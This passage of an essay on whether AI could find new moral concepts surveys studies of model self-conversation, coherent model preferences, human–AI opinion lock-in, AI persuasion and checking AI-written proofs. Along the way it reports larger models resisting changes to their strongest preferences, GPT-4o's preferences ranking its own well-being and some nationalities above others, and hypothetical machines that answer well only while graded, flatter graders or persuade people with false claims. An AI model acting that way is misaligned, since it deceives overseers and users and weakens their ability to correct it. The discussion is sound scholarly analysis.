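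Ko and Geiping support this with a score that divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and treat any result above 1 as a sign of separation. That threshold is too low, because two models whose final replies were scattered over exactly the same region would score 2. Only one of the eight models scored far above that. The repeated runs, which ended in similar regions each time, are better evidence, as is a version without opposing roles, where the models still moved apart.

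When different models talked to each other, some had more influence than others. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The models therefore settled partly on a style of talking, which is not a moral view. Still, the pattern gives some reason to doubt that machines would converge by talking things through. As in the random-walk example, minds can each settle and still end up far apart if they are drawn towards different positions.

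The best-known case involves Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. For its system card, a company's published report on a new model's behaviour, Anthropic let copies of the model talk to each other. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes the instruction to the copies as minimal and open-ended. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90 per cent of the conversations followed a similar pattern. The copies discussed philosophy, then thanked each other profusely, and finally exchanged little more than symbols. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

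Ko and Geiping mention that each copy may be returning its partner's warmth slightly intensified. That would be a simpler explanation than a mind arriving at a deep truth once people leave it alone. Two people who answered every compliment with a bigger one would also become ecstatic, whatever they had first discussed. The conversations settled, but nothing in this description suggests that the copies had found and corrected a moral error.

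*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested whether such conversations change a model's other answers. Six models talked to copies of themselves for 60 messages, then received questionnaires about the world and human nature, along with requests for dangerous scientific help. The conversations consistently shifted their questionnaire answers and increased the share of safe responses. The models responded best overall after reaching the bliss state.

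That result is surprising and useful, but refusing to help make a poison is a narrow test of good values. Much smaller interventions also changed the models' answers. Telling a model only that it was a tax accountant who helped clients evade taxes made it rate the world as less good and less safe, and changed some of its answers on moral and social questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to play the part. A 171-word text about mindfulness and boundless care, which Laukkonen and others had earlier proposed, made models rate the world as safer and more alive. If a sentence or a paragraph can change a model's outlook, a shift after 60 messages doesn't necessarily result from good reasons.

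### Whether preferences grow more coherent with scale

A model's answers could vary with its instructions and still have a stable pattern underneath. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. There were 500 outcomes in all. They repeated the questions with the options in a different order, then gave every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) to fit the choices:

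P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The left side is the probability that the model chooses x, and Φ uses the normal curve to convert the fraction into a probability. If μ(x) is higher than μ(y) by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better these values predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge had more similar preferences.

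Some of the preferences were disturbing, which counts against reading this result as evidence that intelligent minds converge on the right values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model might deny preferring one nationality to another if asked directly. The questions allowed only the reply "A" or "B", so they may have drawn out preferences that would never guide the model in ordinary use. Either way, the preferences were coherent but not good, like those of Gibbard's perfectly consistent Caligula.

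Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models become alike because their developers train them on much of the same text. Consistent with this, Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave the same answers on about half of 119 positions in a questionnaire about worldviews. The models disagreed sharply about a few others, such as collectivism, which only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, endorsed. Eight models are too few to establish the cause, but differences in training or in who supervised it would explain the disagreement more easily than differences in intelligence.

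Mazeika and colleagues also inferred from the models' stated choices that larger models were less willing to accept changes to their strongest preferences, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal protection. They do not claim that the models resist being changed. Such resistance would matter for moral progress, because a mind that protected its present values would have little reason to reflect on them.

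### Feedback between people and models

People and models learn from each other. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worry that models learn opinions from people, repeat them back and then learn them again. Someone who hears her own opinion from a model may take it for independent confirmation.

Their mathematical version has one AI adviser and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity from imperfect observations. The adviser gives each person's stated view a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's view a weight of λ₂. Nobody allows for the fact that the adviser's view already includes their own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to reach the truth if:

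(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Borrowed confidence is multiplied by the left side each time it travels from the people to the adviser and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the left side is 0.64, so confidence borrowed from early opinion shrinks to about 1 per cent of its original strength after ten round trips. With both weights at 0.12, the left side is 1.44, and that confidence becomes 38 times as strong. New observations add confidence only at a steady rate, so the borrowed confidence outgrows them, and the group becomes more and more certain of whatever its first few observations happened to suggest.

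Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition is harder to meet in a large population than it looks. Fact-checking, and anything models learn independently of people, would also counteract the echo. The proof assumes that a true answer exists. A moral anti-realist could accept the mathematics and say that the group had lost its variety of opinion but had not fallen into error.

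Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people began with opinions taken from an online debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for the young. On all four topics, their opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But the participants received no new evidence, and they were all copies of one small model, so they may have converged more easily than people would.

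The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed more than 800,000 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year, and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in what the users wrote. Variety fell over the year among people talking to GPT-4 but rose among those talking to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

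The changes at chatbot updates are suggestive, because most other influences on conversation would not shift on those dates. But a new version might also attract different uses, and people may raise fewer subjects without holding fewer opinions about them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots. If the hypothesis is right, a society could reach moral agreement through its use of chatbots without anyone having reflected, while its members felt unusually confident that they had reached it through reflection.

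### Whether a model has found a new moral concept

None of these studies shows a new moral concept originating with a model. Most could not have, because they scored models against criteria, votes or questionnaires that came from people. Zhu and Lazar came closest to an open search. In a set of 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 considerations that only the models listed and 2,542 that only the philosophers listed.

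The models added useful but familiar considerations. Many concerned practical wisdom, such as offering feasible steps, or humility about the limits of one's knowledge. Others mentioned deception, dignity or shame. These additions apply old values to other cases, which is the lowest of the three grades of novelty. They give some support to the idea that a more patient mind can notice things people overlook.

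*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (Zgliczyński-Cuber, 2025) proposes that suitably designed AI systems could study moral traditions from many cultures and periods and detect "meta-patterns" that human minds cannot see. A meta-pattern must appear in different ethical systems, be coherent, give sensible answers in new cases and remain stable as circumstances change. Further tests are meant to separate real patterns from accidents in the data, for example by checking whether a pattern found in medical ethics also works in business ethics.

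The hypothesis has no experimental support. A machine could plausibly find unnoticed regularities in moral writing, since machines find unexpected regularities in other large collections of data. But the four conditions cannot show that a pattern is new, because the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated, seems to meet all of them and is thousands of years old. And if a pattern must already appear in several human traditions, finding it would be more like discovering a grammar rule that speakers had always followed than like learning to care in a new way.

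Zgliczyński-Cuber also suggests that a real pattern should help predict how moral opinion will change. A correct forecast would be useful to historians, but it would not show that the pattern was a moral insight, because opinion can change for the worse.

### Lu's conditions for an AI's own ethics

A new moral concept from an AI might count for little if the AI were only rearranging what people had taught it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) sets out three conditions an AI would have to meet to have an ethics of its own. It must have moral reasoning, which includes working out for itself which principles to follow. It must have moral intentionality, meaning that it aims to do what those principles say is right. It must also have moral reflection, meaning that it revises the principles when it finds inconsistencies in them. A military drone that gets better at sparing medics through training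 would not meet the last condition, because it has only become better at earning rewards.

Lu holds that current language models fail the first condition because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next token and cannot derive their own principles. The point about next-token prediction fits badly with Lu's claim elsewhere in the article that what a system can do matters, not how it does it. By that standard, a model would meet the condition if it could develop principles that its training did not supply and then follow them in new cases. The experiments on reasoning and self-conversation give little sign that models can do this. Changing a label from one familiar theory to another is not deriving a principle, and the copies of Claude Opus 4 did not start expressing gratitude because they had noticed a contradiction.

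Lu compares two game-playing systems to explain what would count as success. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and judging them by rules people had written. AlphaGo and its successors learned Go partly or wholly by playing against themselves, and found strategies that professional players then studied and adopted. Lu thinks that if an AI developed moral principles in a comparable way, and people could learn from them, the principles could reasonably be called its own.

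Ethics is harder to learn through self-play than Go. The rules of Go determine who wins, so AlphaGo could learn from its own games, and professionals could see that its strange moves worked. Copies of a language model discussing ethics have no such result to learn from. They can only respond to each other, and may drift as they did in the bliss conversations.

### Human text and human approval

Language models seem to learn moral distinctions from human writing early in training. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes work by Reblitz-Richardson on OLMo-2, a model with published training details. A simple statistical test of the model's internal activity could distinguish moral from neutral text at the first layer, and the test reached its full accuracy early in training. Models may also pick up imbalances in human writing. Chiu and colleagues found that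 models reasoned better in the style of Kant or Bentham than in that of Aristotle, and suggest that academic writing may give Kant and Bentham more space.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after the later stage of training, in which developers favour answers that people prefer. The model's ratings of how good, safe and alive the world is all fell from within the normal human range to below it. This is only one model, but the change shows that a model's apparent outlook can depend on choices its developers made, perhaps without intending that effect.

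A medical ethicist trained MedEthEx, an older system, by telling it which response was right in a series of cases, and it learned a rule for predicting her answers in others. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it could at best approximate that one ethicist, and could not learn from two who disagreed. A language model learns from millions of people, so it can draw on far more knowledge than any one of them has. But developers still reward it for answers that people recognise as good. If it produced a value that no one could yet appreciate, raters would probably mark it down as a mistake, and further training would make it less likely to recur.

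Developers have trained these models to sound like thoughtful people, so the models' lack of new moral concepts is weak evidence about what a more intelligent mind could find, and their agreement with each other is weak evidence that intelligent minds converge. A concept that looked new would need checking against the training text, because a model might have taken it from a little-read author.

Researchers could reduce these problems by training a model only on text written before 1975 and giving it women's accounts of their working lives. If it identified sexual harassment as a distinct wrong, without hints from people who already had the concept, it would have done something close to what the women in Ithaca did. Researchers would have difficulty finding enough text and keeping later ideas out of the training data. Success would also show only that a machine could form a concept that humans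 can form. But researchers would know what to look for, which they would not if no human had ever had the concept.

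## How people could check a moral claim they cannot follow

Suppose a machine far more capable than any person claims that it is wrong to name a child after a dead relative. Its reasons run to thousands of pages and depend on concepts that no one who has studied them understands. Expectant parents who want to do the right thing would have to decide whether to believe it.

Philosophers call it moral testimony when someone accepts a moral claim because another person says it, without grasping the reasons for it. People accept most other things this way. Few people who take antibiotics could explain how the drugs work, and nobody thinks worse of them for trusting a doctor. Many philosophers think ethics is different.

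### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, discusses an example from Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She asks a usually reliable friend, who says it is, and Eleanor believes her without thinking further. Many readers find this troubling, though they would not find it odd if she asked the same friend whether a mushroom was poisonous.

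*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) considers several explanations, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that relying on others damages a person's character. In earlier work, Hills argued that adults should aim at moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why an act is wrong. Eleanor now has a belief about meat, but she could not say whether it applies to oysters.

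Sarah McGrath thinks the oddity of deferring to others on moral questions is a problem for moral realists. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she argues that if there are unobvious moral facts, some people should be better placed than others to find them, and deferring to those people should seem as ordinary as deferring about geography. In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), she had suggested that we lack an independent way to identify moral experts. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check whether someone judges moral questions well, we have to answer those questions ourselves, using the judgement we hoped to improve on.

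Sliwa replies that people take moral advice all the time. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They would save money if it were fair, and might talk themselves into thinking so, so they ask a friend who has nothing at stake. A friend may also have had more practice at judging such questions, as an experienced doctor has at reading X-rays. On this view, Eleanor's mistake was to rely on one friend about a question that divides thoughtful people, when another friend might have told her the opposite. The owner of a possible Monet would make the same mistake by trusting one expert while others disagreed.

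Sliwa also points out that people have no independent check on their own moral judgement either, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer their own judgement to a friend's. She seems right about the wedding, where the friend shares the couple's idea of fairness and only applies it better. Her argument helps the expectant parents less. Sliwa requires some reason to think that an adviser is reliable on the particular question, such as sensible answers to related ones, and nobody knows which questions are related to the machine's claim about names.

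*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that the suspicion arises because people usually defer to someone no better placed than they are. If so, it should fade once an adviser plainly knows more. The parents would still lack understanding, and would not know whether the rule covered middle names. But *The New Puzzle of Moral Deference* (2020) objects that the same complaint would count against trusting an intuition one cannot explain, which people often do. Deferring to the machine could therefore be reasonable if the parents had good evidence that it was reliable.

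### What mathematicians can check

Mathematicians already face a version of the parents' problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of results from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

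He might still have good reason to believe the result. OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The checking program applies fixed rules to see whether each line follows from earlier ones, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do.

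Much of the collection lacked this protection. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after their release. A wrong sign invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two, and OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but worries about the ones that no computer has checked.

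With Lean, mathematicians can know that a conclusion follows from its premises, and they mostly agree on which basic premises to accept. Lean cannot check whether a theorem matters or whether its assumptions are the ones they intended. Some mathematicians also have a complaint like Hills's, that a proof nobody understands gives them little to build on.

A programmer could write a moral argument in Lean too. Suppose the machine argued that it is wrong to make one person carry another's unfinished life, and that parents do this when they reuse a dead relative's name. The computer would confirm that the conclusion follows, but it could not determine whether the first premise is true or what "carrying an unfinished life" means. Most moral disputes are about premises, so the check would leave most of the doubt in place. For an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer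 science*, OpenAI helped turn the model's proofs into Lean and took responsibility for their correctness, but nobody could honestly take that responsibility for the claim about names.

### Partial substitutes for a proof checker

People could first check the machine's record. They might train a version only on writing from before 1700 and ask it about slavery and judicial torture, which people have since come to condemn. Good answers would be impressive, but there are few settled questions to ask, and a machine that is wrong 14 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting all of 20 independent questions right. Humans have already answered these questions, so success on them would be little evidence that the machine is right about a claim beyond human understanding. A machine with the goal of gaining influence could also answer well for as long as people were grading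 it. If people graded it on questions settled in future, its advice to millions of users might have produced the agreement that counted in its favour.

A second machine might reach the same conclusion about names. Suppose each machine is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and people start with no idea of the answer. If the machines err independently, an answer they agree on is about 94 per cent likely to be right. If they both repeat the same source on half of all questions, and that source is also right 80 per cent of the time, the figure drops to about 86 per cent. If they always repeat it, the second machine adds no evidence. Today's models learn from much of the same text, so two companies' models may be far from independent. Agreement would be more convincing if the machines had learned from different material and by different methods, though they might still share an error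 that any machine built to predict human writing tends to make.

Factual claims are easier to check. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined women in labour. Deaths on the ward fell sharply, although he could not correctly explain why. The doctors could see the improvement without following his reasons because they already wanted fewer mothers to die. If the machine predicted that children named after dead relatives would have more nightmares, researchers could count the nightmares. But if its objection concerned something that nobody had ever cared about, no familiar measure would show whether it was right. A machine could also get every fact right and reason without error, yet start from a terrible premise, as Gibbard's consistent Caligula does.

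People could also proceed in small steps, as one of Carlsmith's readers suggested, by judging a slightly wiser machine and letting it judge the next. Each judge would understand most of what it was judging. But if each step had a 99 per cent chance of preserving what people cared about, and the steps were independent, a hundred steps would have only about a 37 per cent chance of preserving it throughout. Each new judge would also use standards that earlier steps had changed. Davidson's doubt about the chain of translators applies here too, since people at the start would have to wonder whether a machine many steps later meant what they would mean when it reported that all was well.

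Passing all these tests would be much better evidence than passing one, because a machine that had memorised the right answers might still fail on facts, and one that flattered its graders might disagree with a machine built elsewhere. How much evidence people need also depends on what they would lose by being wrong. The parents would lose little by choosing another name, so fairly weak evidence might be enough. If the machine claimed that some group of people did not matter, the same evidence would be far too weak to justify acting on the claim. Even rules that are easy to follow can add up, however, and a machine that issued a hundred of them a day would soon control people's lives.

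### Why being convinced is weak evidence

The parents might talk to the machine and come away convinced, even though they could not have followed the full argument. Their conviction would normally be some evidence that the argument is good, because people who change their minds after hearing a case have often heard a good one. It is weaker evidence when the speaker is unusually persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with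 an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals and had about eight paid hours to research them. They earned more if they did well against the AI. Forty-three later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

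| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

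The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when a larger share of that partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05).

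This last finding matters most for the parents. How much they should learn from being convinced depends on how often the speaker would convince them of something false:

odds after = odds before × P(convinced if true) / P(convinced if false)

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. If a friend would convince a listener of 60 per cent of the true claims the friend argued for and 20 per cent of the false ones, being convinced raises the chance that the claim is true to 75 per cent. If a brilliant persuader would convince the same listener of 95 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones, being convinced raises the chance only to about 51 per cent, even though the listener feels surer than she did with the friend.

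These figures are invented, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure the real ones. The proposals were political, so there was no agreed list of which were correct, and the researchers did not randomly assign persuaders to tell the truth or lie. The participants were also paid volunteers typing to strangers, and people might be harder to persuade on a deeply held moral view. Still, the experiments show that feeling convinced is not a safe substitute for checking. High ratings are not a safe substitute either. Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice above a newspaper ethicist's, but a persuasive writer could earn high ratings whatever it recommended.

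Waiting may help. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. If parents still accepted the machine's claim after a year, its eloquence would be less likely to be the reason. But, as with the voters in Dallas, a view that fades isn't necessarily a bad one, and a machine that people consulted every day could keep renewing its effect.

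### Advisers, questioners and a model's constitution

Some philosophers have designed moral advisers that would require less trust. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu adapt Firth's ideal observer. Their system would collect far more information than a person can, apply it consistently and without emotion, and recommend what to do. It would work from the user's own moral principles, unlike Firth's observer. A woman who wanted to avoid contributing to animal suffering could ask which restaurant to choose, and the system would base its recommendation on information about farms and suppliers she had never heard of.

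She could check some of those facts and would already accept the principle. But the adviser could not tell her that the principle was wrong, so it might help a careful racist to be more consistently racist. It also could not pass on the claim about names unless that claim followed from something the parents already believed.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers think such an adviser would also leave its user too passive. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), they propose a system that mostly asks questions. It would press a user for evidence, point out unclear words and faulty steps in her reasoning, and raise objections she had not considered, but leave the conclusion to her. This meets Hills's demand for understanding much better. But *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony itself can provide understanding when speaker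 and listener work together, so an assistant that explained its views need not be worse than one that only asked questions.

A Socratic assistant could not lead the parents to a conclusion whose reasons they could not grasp. That protects them from accepting strange claims on trust, but it also means they would never benefit from such a claim if it were true. Questions can also persuade. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads an enslaved boy to a result in geometry through a series of questions, and readers have long complained that the questions contain the answer. The boy could see from the diagram that the answer was right, but a person led through moral questions has no diagram, and a system that chose the questions and their order could strongly influence her conclusion.

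Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic hopes that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use "legitimate dialogue and argument" to help them see further too. It doesn't want Claude to influence people in ways that bypass their reason. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, but Anthropic wants it to behave conventionally by default. It also wants Claude to treat a serious conflict with basic values that most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

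This approach separates what a model may think from what it may do, which seems sensible while nobody can verify a model's values. It would have hindered someone like Woolman less than a mind with a new way of valuing, because he appealed to a religion the slaveholders already professed. If Claude became sure that the parents were about to do something wrong but could not explain why in terms they understood, it could tell them so and leave the choice to them. They might then go on doing harm for generations. Dialogue also has to be legitimate, and the results on false claims suggest that listeners will not always notice when it isn't. Limiting the model to slower, shorter messages would give them more time to think, but in the experiments an AI limited in this way was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

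### Ants giving instructions to humans

All three approaches assume that people can say what they want a machine to do for them. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts that people could tell a mind as far above them as they are above ants what they want it to do. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them on the ants' own terms, and writes short memoirs in these humans' voices.

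In the first, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, as the ants would wish. They never study disease, so when ants start dying in large numbers, the humans carry on with their work. In another, the humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside the ants, just to kill the anteaters. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm.

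Safer instructions make the humans less useful to the ants. Humans who are only allowed to give information can tell the ants where food is, but cannot explain a deadly fungus. If they are allowed to act, but only in ways that ants recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but not develop a treatment. A model that is only allowed to talk to people would be in a similar position if it discovered something they could not understand.

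In the last memoir, the instruction is instead to do what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about how to determine such preferences. Conitzer suspects that the question may have no answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own opinion of what is good for them.

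The expectant parents could run into the same difficulty. They might ask whether they would agree with the machine if they understood it, but with that understanding they might care about very different things, as Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self did. They might instead ask whether using the name is really wrong, but the machine could answer with an alternative normative concept that it used the way they use "wrong". The parents and the machine might not notice that it had answered a different question.

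Unlike ants, people can ask for an explanation, notice that they have not understood it, and refuse to go along. Conitzer considers the possibility that a person could follow a superintelligent machine on any single subject with a lifetime of study and help from AI. If so, specialists could check its moral claims for everyone else. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this, and mentions that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. They can test its predictions without that grasp, but nobody has found a comparable test for ethics.

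Conitzer thinks people would have more reason to trust such a machine if moral realism were true, because there would be moral facts and the machine would be more likely than people to find them. He also asks whether people would accept the answer if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. They could not check that claim any better than the claim about names, and if they acted on it and it was false, humanity would die out by mistake.
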